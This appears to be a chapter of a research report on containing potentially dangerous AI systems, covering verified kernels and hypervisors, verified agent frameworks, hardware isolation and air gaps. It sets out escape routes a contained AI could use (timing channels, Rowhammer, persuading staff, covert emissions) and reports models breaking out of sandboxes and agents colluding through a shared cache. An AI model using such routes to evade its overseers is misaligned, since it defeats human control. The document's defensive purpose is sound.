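Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes, and an outsider has changed that address. The quarantined model returns the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan. The interpreter tracks where the address came from and who may read the report. A suitable policy will block sending the report to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

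These labels describe data instead of giving access to a resource, so they are not quite capabilities in the operating system's sense. With capabilities alone, a stranger's text can still influence how an agent uses its access, and the labels address this weakness.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which considers multi-agent systems, calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs.

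These results concern attackers outside the agent. CaMeL trusts the planning model because outsiders can't reach it, but in a container for a strategically superior system, the planning model may be the threat. It would choose every tool call, and only the interpreter and the policies could stop it. Even if both worked perfectly, they would allow any harmful action that the policies permit. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to change a company's software can use the capability it needs for its job to insert a deliberate flaw.

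## What does a formally verified sandbox guarantee?

The limits in a capability system hold only if the kernel's code enforces them correctly. Tests can't establish this, because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a strategically superior system will look for the others. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, covers every input. The strength of its guarantee therefore depends on the specification and the proof's assumptions, not on how good the contained system is at finding flaws.

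### From specification to checked proof

A specification defines in exact logical terms what a program may do. A kernel's specification might require that a program requesting memory receive a block that no other program is using. The implementation is the code that runs, and it has to determine details that the specification leaves open, such as which free block to hand out.

A *refinement proof* shows that the implementation never does anything the specification rules out. Let exec(P, s, a) be all the states that system P can reach from state s through the steps a. The code C refines the specification A if

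exec(C, s, a) ⊆ exec(A, s, a) for every s and a.

To prove that code follows its specification, engineers usually define which states of the code correspond to which states of the specification, and show that the two start in corresponding states. Then they show that for every step the code can take, the specification has a matching step that leads to a corresponding state. The two therefore still correspond after any number of steps.

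A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof, whoever wrote it, only if each step follows from the rules of logic. In Isabelle, a widely used proof checker, every step must pass through a small core of code, so a bug elsewhere in the tool can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

### Proving a kernel correct

seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel with a complete proof of this sort. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification of everything the kernel does. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof runs to about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof the second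 time.

The proof's model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs too. If the proof's assumptions hold, no system call, however malformed, can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or make it misuse memory. System calls are the main attack surface a kernel presents to a contained AI system.

Most of the effort went into *invariants*, facts that must be true before and after every system call. One is that each capability points to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and every kernel operation has to preserve them all. A small, independent system call took one day to add and less than a week to verify. Interrupts and a new way of managing memory took some months to add and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Keeping a kernel verified by hand would take a great deal of work if it gained features as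 fast as Linux does.

Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and a move to another processor had already revealed. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a large share could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. It also did not verify about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines as verified. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that connects the C code to the binary code that the processor executes.

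A proof that code matches its specification rules out whole classes of error, such as reading memory through a bad pointer, whatever the specification says. Klein and colleagues concede that the code can still have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", but they note that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the code in the same notation and much easier to reason about.

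### What one partition can learn about another

A correct kernel might still let a contained program get information it shouldn't have. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem. It divides the machine into *partitions*, groups of programs with their own memory and capabilities, and uses a policy to define which partitions may send information to which others.

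Suppose two states of the machine look identical to partition P and to every partition that may send it information, but differ in a secret held elsewhere. After the same step, the two resulting states must again look identical to P. If this holds for every step, nothing P can observe depends on the secret. The proof assumes that all programs are malicious, cooperate with each other, and know the kernel's code and configuration.

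Ordinary refinement isn't enough for this. In the memory example, the specification allows the kernel to hand out any free block, so an implementation could choose the block according to another partition's secret and leak the secret while still satisfying the specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove these open choices from seL4's specification wherever a program could see the result, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

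The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that gives up a capability may be able to detect whether another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues avoided this leak by requiring spare copies of such capabilities, and avoided a second channel by disabling all interrupts except the timer's. They changed very little C code. They wrote that the proof made seL4 hardly more secure but gave people much better reason to trust it.

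Two exclusions matter a great deal for AI. The proof assumes that devices can't read or write memory by themselves. Graphics processors normally do, so the proof doesn't cover a partition that trains a model on one. It also covers almost nothing about timing, and programs that share a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, can still signal to each other through it.

### Adding time to the proof

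When one program uses the cache, it may push out another program's data, and the second program can then detect that its memory accesses have become slower. *Time protection* is a set of operating-system measures against this. Sison (2026) explains three of them in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The kernel divides any cache it can and gives each program its own part. When it switches programs, it wipes the caches and other processor state that it can't divide. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because how long the wiping takes may depend on what the last program did.

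Permitted communication makes this harder. In a one-way channel, S may write to a page of shared memory and T may only read it. But when T reads the page, it changes what is in the part of the cache that holds the page, and S can detect this by timing its next access. Information then flows from T to S, even though the memory permissions allow it to flow only from S to T. Sison concludes that the kernel must also wipe the cache entries for shared memory.

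Researchers have built time protection into versions of seL4 and measured it on Arm and x86 processors, and later moved it to a RISC-V processor with extra hardware support. Proving that it works requires a description of every part of the processor that affects timing, and manufacturers of ordinary processors don't usually publish one. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the isolation in standard hardware and operating systems is too weak to keep secrets from malicious code on the same machine, but that strong isolation is possible if the hardware supports it. A builder who uses an ordinary server should therefore assume that seL4's proofs don't rule out timing channels.

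### Verified hypervisors and WebAssembly

seL4's early proofs covered a machine with one processor core. CertiKOS, from Yale University, extended verification to several cores working at once. As ZDNet's *Unhackable OS?* describes it, the CertiKOS kernel could also act as a hypervisor for several copies of Linux, with about the same overhead as KVM, but didn't yet have a verified file system or storage.

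In 2021, researchers at Columbia University published SeKVM, a modified version of KVM. They moved the code that controls access to virtual machines' memory and processor state into a small core, and treated the rest of KVM and the Linux host as untrusted. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even from an attacker who controls everything outside the core.

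Amazon has taken a similar design into commercial use. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component, written in Rust, beneath the rest of the company's hypervisor. It controls all access to virtual machines' memory and processor state, and since June 2026 it has been running on all of Amazon's rented servers that use the Graviton5 processor, as Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. In *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe about 330,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs, which establish three kinds of property:

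- Functional correctness: each verified operation does what its specification says, finishes, and causes no memory or runtime errors.
- Confidentiality: an observer can't distinguish between two states of a virtual machine that differ only in its private data, apart from information that the design deliberately releases.
- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of another.

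Mulligan (2025) announced the project in *Nitro Isolation Engine* and wrote that the engine behaves as specified for all operations, but Becker and colleagues report narrower coverage. The proofs cover creating, running and shutting down virtual machines and part of the memory fault handling. Managing attached devices and part of the interrupt handling are not yet covered. AI developers would most want the device management verified, because graphics processors are attached devices. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs but has not yet done so. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

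These hypervisor proofs show that a virtual machine's data is protected from its surroundings, but containment requires protecting the surroundings from the virtual machine. The proofs provide some of this protection, since a contained AI system can't read or alter the other virtual machines on the host. However, if the system took over an unverified part of the hypervisor, it could use any network connection or device that the part controls, even though the other machines' data would remain safe under the theorem. SeKVM has the same limit, because its proof allows for a hostile Linux host but doesn't restrict what that host may send to the internet.

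WebAssembly, a program format that web browsers use for untrusted code, comes closer to what a container needs. Each program gets its own block of memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies. A compiler usually translates the program into the processor's own instructions, and a compiler bug could remove a check that enforces these limits. In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program stays inside its sandbox. Containment doesn't depend on whether the program still does what its author intended. The host's functions need a separate argument that they are safe, because the program can call them in any order and with any input.

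### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

A kernel proof covers memory and capabilities, but the builder of a container also cares about actions such as sending a file. Software called an *agent framework* carries out these actions when a language model outputs a request for them. Moon and Varshney propose verifying the framework.

The framework is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declares the AI as a function with no body. Dafny must then check that the framework follows its policy for every value the function could return. Researchers call this *havoc* semantics. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training, goals or skill.

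The theorem compares an abstract model M of the framework with a more detailed description I of its implementation. In either one, the AI issues an action a in state s. The framework responds with an event e, such as reading a file or refusing, and moves to state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is permitted. The theorem has two conditions:

- **A1.** In M, every step satisfies the policy Π_M, whatever sequence of actions the AI issues.
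- **A2.** I refines M. The two start in corresponding states, and every step in I has a matching step in M with the same action. Whenever the step in M satisfies Π_M, the step in I satisfies its own policy, Π_I.

If A1 and A2 both hold, every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever the AI does. For any sequence of actions from any AI, A2 implies that M has a sequence of steps that uses the same actions and matches the steps of I one by one. By A1, all of those steps are permitted in M, so by A2 the matching steps of I satisfy Π_I.

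The theorem is about mathematical descriptions. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney also assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the modeled interface. If the agent can open a network connection directly, the theorem remains true but doesn't restrict that connection.

### A policy that allows only host A

Suppose the agent has one kind of action, Send(h, m), which asks the framework to send message m to host h. The policy says that every message the framework sends must go to host A. The model has a single rule:

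```
Send(h, m):
    if h = A, send m to A
    otherwise, send nothing
```

A1 holds for any h and m. If h is A, the message goes to A, as the policy requires. If h is anything else, the framework sends nothing, so it can't break the policy. These two cases cover every possible action, and because the rule is the same at every step, they also cover every sequence of actions, however long.

A2 connects the rule to the real code. If a programmer skipped the check for empty messages, sending an empty message to host B would be a step of the implementation with no matching step in the model, and the verifier would reject the proof.

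The theorem doesn't restrict what m contains. It may be a summary of test results or a stolen access key, and the policy permits both. The theorem also doesn't cover what host A does after receiving the message. If A forwards messages to the internet, the agent can reach the internet even though the proof is correct. The container that failed in July 2026 did so at an internal service that the agents had permission to use, and a verified check on destinations would have allowed their requests to it. The agent could also use the timing of permitted messages as a covert channel, which the formal model doesn't describe.

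A builder can strengthen the policy, for instance by allowing only messages from a fixed list of 16. Each message then carries at most four bits, not counting any information in its timing. Restrictions like this are easy to state and prove, but they remove much of what makes an agent useful. At the other extreme, most coding agents are allowed to run any shell command. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as good as whatever confines the shell.

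### What remains in the trusted base

After the proof, the trusted computing base still includes the policy, the definitions that link the formal model to the implementation, and effect exclusivity. It also includes Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the AI's text into a typed action. The trusted computing base does not include the AI, its prompts or its training.

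Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Their version has an interface with four kinds of action, and it lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny translates the verified code into Python. The Python code behaved correctly in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, but nobody has verified the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware it runs on. Moon and Varshney recommend ordinary sandboxing for those layers.

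In a comparison of safety methods, Moon and Varshney rate process and capability sandboxes as "empirical" and containment verification as "universal". The "empirical" rating is fair to Docker and Firecracker but not to seL4, whose proofs also cover everything a program might do. Such proofs complement containment verification, because a verified kernel can give only the framework a capability for the network, which lets a builder largely prove effect exclusivity instead of assuming it.

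### Scanning sandbox code with a solver

Fully verifying existing sandbox code would be a huge task. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposes the easier step of checking for arithmetic errors before deployment with Z3, a *solver* that decides whether any values satisfy a given set of conditions. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for each of n items and computes the total as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2³² − 1. Z3 finds a value of n for which the total exceeds this limit and wraps around to a small number, so the program would reserve too little memory. If the programmer limits n to 2²⁸ − 1, the largest total is 2³² − 16, and Z3 proves that no permitted value causes the error.

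Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for such patterns in C and C++ code and passes each one to Z3. He reports finding flaws in four projects: two NASA flight-software frameworks, the encryption library wolfSSL and the messaging program Mosquitto. wolfSSL's developers confirmed the report the same day and fixed the code, but did not confirm that the flaw threatened security. Mosquitto's maintainers acknowledged the report about their code. For the NASA projects, the paper records only that Blain sent reports.

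The solver analyzes a simplified fragment of the program. A check elsewhere may prevent an error the solver reports, and Blain didn't measure how often that happens. A clean result rules out one kind of error in that fragment, which is a much narrower claim than seL4's.

The paper also offers a hypothetical reconstruction of an April 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos got out of a sandbox during a test in which it was asked to try. Blain had no access to the sandbox's code, and Anthropic hasn't said what kind of flaw was involved. He argues that a scan would probably have revealed the flaw if the source code was in a form his tool could read and the flaw was an arithmetic error that matched a pattern the tool checks for. None of these conditions has been confirmed, so the incident isn't evidence that scanning works. The case for scanning is that it takes little effort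 and removes some flaws before a contained system can look for them.

### How containment can fail while the proof holds

Murray and colleagues point out that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs. In their analysis, the proof was wrong, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property it established was weaker than people thought.

For AI containers, a weak or wrong specification is probably the most serious of these problems. The host A policy is one line long and still misses most of what its author would care about. No one has a formal definition of a message that manipulates its reader, so no proof can show that a sandbox blocks such messages. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and persuasion for this reason.

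The hardware model can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because its model of the machine doesn't include those registers. Even hardware that matches the model can have physical faults, which no proof about software can rule out.

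A sandbox built on a verified kernel also relies on unverified parts. Sison describes the verification of the drivers and other services around seL4 as work in progress, and some of it needs new methods. For example, a program that waits for a message stops in the middle of a system call while other programs run. Sison considers proving that such calls do what the waiting program expects an unsolved problem. Whoever assigns the capabilities at startup can also get the policy wrong, and even a correct kernel will enforce that policy.

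A system can contain a verified kernel and still be mostly unverified. For example, Shimizu (2026) built a web server system on the verified seL4 kernel with help from AI. The system separates its work into five isolated components, so that the one with the encryption key can't reach the internal servers. Its important parts passed 13 automated bounded checks, which examine all behavior up to a limited size. Shimizu doesn't present these checks as a proof that the whole system is free of bugs.

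Faulty tools look like the smallest risk, at least when nobody is trying to exploit them. Compilers do mistranslate programs, but a study the seL4 project cites found no such errors in the central stage of CompCert, which has a correctness proof, after about six processor-years of searching. It found them in that stage of every other compiler it tested. Murray and colleagues consider errors in the proof itself "a non-issue in practice", since independent programs can recheck an Isabelle proof. Lean, another proof language, has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that its checker exists in several versions, written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

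Confidence in proof checkers comes from a time when people wrote the proofs and weren't trying to fool the checker. If an untrusted AI system writes the proofs, the checker becomes part of the container's attack surface. Using several independent checkers then matters more, for the same reasons as using several independent layers of containment, and it carries the same risk that they share a flaw.

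### What AI has done to the cost

By late 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to write. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that AI models turned 39 sections of a topology textbook into 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 active days. That is more than a third of the length of the 2009 seL4 proof, also written in Isabelle. The comparison overstates what AI did, because a textbook already explains why each theorem is true, and length doesn't make a proof better. But proofs on this scale are no longer unusual. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher produced with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean.

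Proofs about software are messier, and progress on them has been less complete. GPT-4 proved only about 20% of one set of theorems from the seL4 project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines trained language models with Isabelle's search tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark. But people had already written those theorems, including the invariants. In the first stage of the original project, finding and proving invariants took 80% of the effort.

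Engineers also work directly with AI on proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. Two members of the Nitro team have since built tools that let AI agents carry out Isabelle proofs by themselves, as Paulson describes in *AI and Isabelle*. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, credits AI models with making such tools "vastly easier to use" in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). Several new companies hope to verify software in hours or days instead of the years experts need, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. None of these results is a complete AI-written proof of a kernel or hypervisor.

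Moon and Varshney had AI write both the specification and the proof. Their system used two Claude models and 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, which developers can easily afford. One model had to write the safety property without seeing the framework's code, because otherwise it might just describe what the code already does. Automatic tests then checked that the verifier would reject a proof with its main content removed and a proof with a deliberate mistake.

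All four runs passed every test, but one of the passes was worthless. In that run, the model could see the code, which Moon and Varshney had allowed in some runs for comparison. The standard template for the safety property had no field for the kind of data the agent used, and the model left the nearest field empty. As a result, the property required only that every item in an empty list be safe. Dafny proved this trivially true property, but the agent's real actions were never checked.

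An untrusted model can do most of the work of verifying a container, as long as independent checkers accept the result. But a checker can't determine whether the specification matches what the builders wanted. Somebody has to read it, and seL4's abstract specification alone is 4,900 lines long.

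## What do hardware isolation and air gaps add?

All the proofs in the previous section assume that the hardware behaves as its model describes, and every sandbox relies on the processor to keep programs out of each other's memory. Builders can depend less on these assumptions by having the contained system share less hardware with its supervising software, or by running the system on a machine that isn't wired to anything else.

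### How a processor separates programs

A processor runs every program at a *privilege level*. Ordinary programs run at the lowest level, the kernel at a higher one, and a hypervisor at a higher one still. Instructions that change memory settings or control devices work only at the higher levels. If an ordinary program tries to run one, the processor blocks it and transfers control to the kernel.

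The processor also keeps programs from using the real addresses of the memory chips. A program uses *virtual* addresses, and the processor's memory management unit looks up each one in a *page table* that the kernel maintains. The table divides memory into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and records each block's real location and whether the program may read it, write to it or run it as code. Each program has its own table, so two programs can use the same virtual address and reach different places in memory. A program can't access memory that isn't in its table, much as a program in a capability system can't use a resource it has no capability for.

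In a virtual machine, the guest kernel's page table maps to what appear to be physical addresses, and the hypervisor's table translates those into real ones. An AI system that has taken over the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's table, but it can still reach only the memory that the hypervisor's table lists.

### Devices that read memory by themselves

Page tables don't restrict graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and other devices that access memory directly. An *input-output memory management unit* (IOMMU) sits between these devices and memory, and looks up every address they request in a table that the host or hypervisor maintains. A builder who assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine can limit the GPU's table to that machine's memory, so a request for any other address fails.

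This arrangement also puts the GPU's large driver inside the virtual machine, so exploiting a flaw in the driver gives the contained system no access beyond that machine. But the IOMMU checks only the addresses a device uses, so any host software that reads data written by the device is part of the attack surface. The IOMMU also can't prevent changes to the GPU's firmware, which could outlast the virtual machine. On many computers, devices can send data directly to each other unless the host routes that traffic through the IOMMU. Training clusters depend on fast transfers between GPUs, so their builders have a reason to leave the direct routes open.

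### Shared chips leak and corrupt

Page tables and IOMMUs control which addresses a program can use, but programs on one machine still share physical parts. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells packed so densely that heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, an effect called *Rowhammer*. A program can therefore change the kernel's data while accessing only its own memory, and the page table can't prevent this because every access was permitted. Manufacturers have added defenses to newer chips, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

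*Speculative execution* causes leaks instead of corruption. A fast processor guesses what a program will do next and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its caches that another program can sometimes detect by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre, a family of such leaks that became public in 2018, affected almost every fast processor then in use. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) notes that several parts of a processor can hold traces of both a guest and its hypervisor, even though privilege levels officially separate the two.

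Rowhammer is a more serious threat to a container than speculative leaks because it can change the kernel's data, which might give the contained system control of the machine. Speculative leaks only disclose information, though that may include a key that opens another layer.

Flaws like these are hard to repair because the cause is in the chip. Software can often reduce a leak, with some loss of speed, but a complete fix may have to wait for new hardware. OpenAI's internal tests in 2026 suggest that software flaws are easier to fix. Its agents found flaws in the software that runs virtual machines and also communicated with each other through a shared processor cache. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company fixed the software flaws and added monitoring checks to detect when models try to collaborate. These checks may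 detect communication through the cache, but they don't remove the channel.

Builders can also give a contained system its own computer. If that computer holds nothing else of value, the system can't steal another customer's data from it, but the system still shares the machine with its own supervisor.

### Trusted execution environments face the wrong way

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area where a program can run while the rest of the machine, including the kernel and the hypervisor, cannot read or alter its data. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks outside access. Intel and AMD offer versions that protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia offers one for graphics processors. Their main customers want to use a cloud company's computers without having to trust the company.

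Containment must do the opposite and protect the host from the program. A trusted execution environment doesn't limit what the program inside it can send out or request. It can make containment harder by preventing a supervisor from checking the AI system's memory for signs of trouble.

Trusted execution environments are more useful when builders put the supervisor inside and leave the AI system outside. If a small program in a protected area signs every log entry, an AI system that takes over the kernel could stop new entries from arriving, but it couldn't forge old ones without the signing key. These environments also help keep model weights secret. Mickens and colleagues describe a scheme by Nevo and colleagues in which the two highest of five security levels require models to run in such environments. The protection is imperfect because a protected program still shares a processor with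 everything else on the machine, and leaks through speculative execution have exposed data from these environments too.

*Attestation*, which usually comes with a trusted execution environment, is more directly useful for containment. The chip produces a cryptographic summary of the software it has loaded and signs that summary with a key built in by the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can compare the summary with the expected one before trusting the machine. A developer could withhold a model's weights until this check confirms that the machine is running the approved container. Repeating the comparison between tests would help with the secure reset that the 2016 requirements call for, but only for firmware covered by the summary. The summary often omits the small programs inside disks and other devices.

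Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that nothing has changed since it started. It also can't detect an extra cable or a new network card that the summary doesn't cover. Mickens and colleagues therefore want people to inspect the hardware regularly, partly because a contained system might persuade a technician to add hardware.

### Guillotine's separate processors

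At a 2025 workshop on operating systems, Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor for containing AI systems that could threaten humanity. They want to prevent a model from learning how the hypervisor works, which is very hard on an ordinary host because the two take turns on the same processor cores.

Their design therefore has two kinds of core. *Model cores* run only the model's code, and *hypervisor cores* run only the supervisor. Each kind has its own memory and caches. No wires connect a model core to the supervisor's memory, so a faulty page table or a broken privilege level can't give the model access to it.

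A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, step through its program one instruction at a time, clear its caches, or cut its power. It can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model can't create new code or alter existing code.

Much of an ordinary hypervisor exists to manage sharing, so this separation makes a lot of it unnecessary. Guillotine's processor needs no extra page table for guests and no special hypervisor mode. The supervisor doesn't have to imitate devices for the guest or divide one core's time among several guests. Mickens and colleagues also rule out the techniques that speed up an ordinary guest by letting it use hardware directly.

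The model cores and hypervisor cores still share one path. To use a disk, a network or a GPU, the model core writes a request into a small area of memory that both sides can reach and signals a hypervisor core. The supervisor examines the request, operates the device itself and puts the result in the same area. A filter limits how often the model can send signals, so the model can't overwhelm the supervisor. The supervisor grants a capability, called a *port*, for each device the model may use, and can record everything that passes through.

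Running the model and its supervisor on separate hardware removes most of the shared components through which the model could spy on the supervisor. Separate memory should also prevent Rowhammer attacks on the supervisor, provided any memory they share isn't on the same chips as the supervisor's private data. The model could still measure how long the supervisor takes to answer.

The graphics processor (GPU) is a bigger problem. It does most of the computation for a large model, and in this design the supervisor has to operate it. Mickens and colleagues want the supervisor to be small and formally verified, but it would have to include a GPU driver, which is far larger than seL4. Unless someone can write a much smaller driver, the design moves some of the worst code in the container into its trusted computing base.

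The supervisor also depends on a *misbehavior detector* to decide when a model has become dangerous. Mickens and colleagues suggest several ways to build one, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs or examining its internal calculations, but they treat the detector as a black box and assume it works. The detector is therefore also part of the trusted computing base.

Guillotine is for finished models, not for training, which continually changes a model's weights. It also doesn't suit coding agents, because they have to run new code and its locked model cores are meant to prevent that. Developers would need a different container for each of these jobs.

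The paper reports no prototype and no measurements of speed or cost. Some of the parts already exist. Apple's devices lock executable memory in a similar way, and people have verified a small kernel, seL4. But the processor would need a new design, and every request to a GPU would have to wait for the supervisor. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They propose that governments require it for models that pose systemic risks, and that companies that use it face less legal liability.

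### Cutting cables and flooding buildings

Guillotine adds physical switches in case the chips and software fail. It has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens | What it takes to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under supervision | Nothing |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more | A change of settings |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but the supervisor can still examine it | A change of settings |
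| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the power and network cables | Reconnecting the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | New cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | A new data center |

The supervisor's software can only make the level stricter. Five of the seven administrators must agree to relax it, but any three can tighten it. A system would therefore have to persuade five administrators, either to get its restrictions lifted or to stop the administrators from imposing new ones. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, it would succeed about 0.02% of the time, compared with 10% if it only had to persuade a single administrator. Seven colleagues who read the same messages are not independent, so the real advantage of requiring five is probably much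 smaller.

The supervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them. An attack on the console would then stop the model instead of leaving it unsupervised.

Cutting a cable can't recover data that has already left, so these switches depend on a fast alarm and on a person or system that acts on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a failure in the environment's service for looking up internet addresses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A physical switch would have helped only if the alarm had triggered it directly, or if the person who got the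 alarm had been willing to use it. People are likely to be less willing to use a more destructive switch.

### What an air gap leaves exposed

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside computers. Even if a contained system defeats its sandbox, its hypervisor and every router in the building, it can't reach an outside computer through them. This guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on software being correct.

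An air gap serves only one of the three aims of containment well. A system that takes over an air-gapped test machine can change its scores and logs as easily as it could on a connected machine. If the air gap surrounds a whole cluster, separate test runs inside it can still exchange information.

Code hidden in firmware is a longer-lasting problem because it crosses the gap if staff later move an infected disk or graphics card to a connected computer. Staff would have to keep suspect hardware behind the gap until they destroy it, which is expensive when the hardware is a rack of GPUs.

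An air gap can also weaken the layers inside it, because someone has to carry security patches in. Patches for the Copy Fail vulnerability took weeks to reach even connected machines.

### Why people bridge the gap

Staff need to bring in data and software and take out results. Guri (2024) notes in *Mind The Gap* that they usually carry these by hand on USB drives or other removable media. Each transfer briefly bridges the air gap, and attackers have built tools to exploit this. Guri cites a list by the security company ESET of more than 17 hacking operations and tools aimed at air-gapped networks. They include Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which targeted industrial control systems, especially in nuclear facilities, and Agent.btz, which infected a classified US military network. According to media reports, the malicious code arrived on USB drives in both cases.

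These attackers had to get in from outside before they could steal anything, whereas a contained AI system starts inside. It still has to get data out, which Guri considers harder than getting in. Its best chance may be through the people who carry the drives across the air gap, since they have permission to cross it and a reason to do so every day.

Mistakes can also bridge an air gap. Guri lists misconfigured firewalls among the ways into isolated networks. A network behind a firewall still has a connection to the outside, and many networks called "air-gapped" are connected this way and rely on strict rules to limit traffic.

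### How much emissions can carry

Computers give off radio waves, light, sound, heat and vibration, and malicious software can turn any of these into a covert channel. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, measured a radio channel from the memory of ordinary desktop computers to a receiver with a simple antenna:

| Speed | Greatest distance tested at that speed | Errors at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 7 meters | None on any of three computers |
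| 200 bits per second | 4.5 meters | 3–4% of bits |
| 1,000 bits per second | 3 meters | 2–4% of bits |

Sending a 4,096-bit encryption key across an air gap would take about 41 seconds at the slowest speed, 100 bits per second, and about four seconds at the fastest, 1,000 bits per second. At the fastest speed, a page of plain text would take under half a minute, but a model's weights would take centuries.

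Other channels are often slower or harder to set up. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) notes that magnetic channels usually have limited bit rates and that researchers have demonstrated few thermal channels between computers. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes BitWhisper, a thermal channel that carries data in both directions between neighboring machines, so an emission channel can carry information into an isolated machine as well as out of it.

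All this requires a receiver, and in Guri's scenario an outside attacker has one ready and knows the code. A contained AI system would need a collaborator or a nearby device that it had taken control of. Keeping phones and other receivers well away from the machines would defeat the setup Guri tested, although a better antenna might work from further off. Power use is harder to keep private, because a data center's electricity supply crosses the air gap. Babcock and colleagues suggested that an AI system could vary its power consumption to send a message to someone who reads the power-use graphs.

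### One-way links

A *data diode* is a network link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fiber has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. Software flaws can't reverse the flow because the parts needed to send a reply are missing. The capability systems described earlier can also provide a one-way channel, but they enforce the direction in software, and a shared cache may let information flow back.

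A one-way link into the contained system lets staff deliver data and repairs without opening a route out. A one-way link out lets them watch a test from elsewhere, and the system receives no reply through it. The system can still send harmful data over the outward link, and a flaw in the program that reads the data could let the system take over the receiving computer. However, it couldn't see the result and adjust its instructions unless the receiving computer could reach it by another route.

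Ordinary network software expects the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. A diode blocks that confirmation, so the sender has to send the data more than once or add error-correcting codes, and still can't be sure that everything got through. Staff may be tempted to install a second diode pointing the other way. The pair then works as an ordinary two-way connection, and the container again relies on the software at each end.

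### Did developers move to air gaps after July 2026?

The test environment that failed in July 2026 had no air gap, though OpenAI called it "highly isolated" (ITPro, *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*). Within days, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted security experts who wanted real air gaps. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture said air-gapping was no longer really optional, because agents would look for flaws that let them move from one layer to the next.

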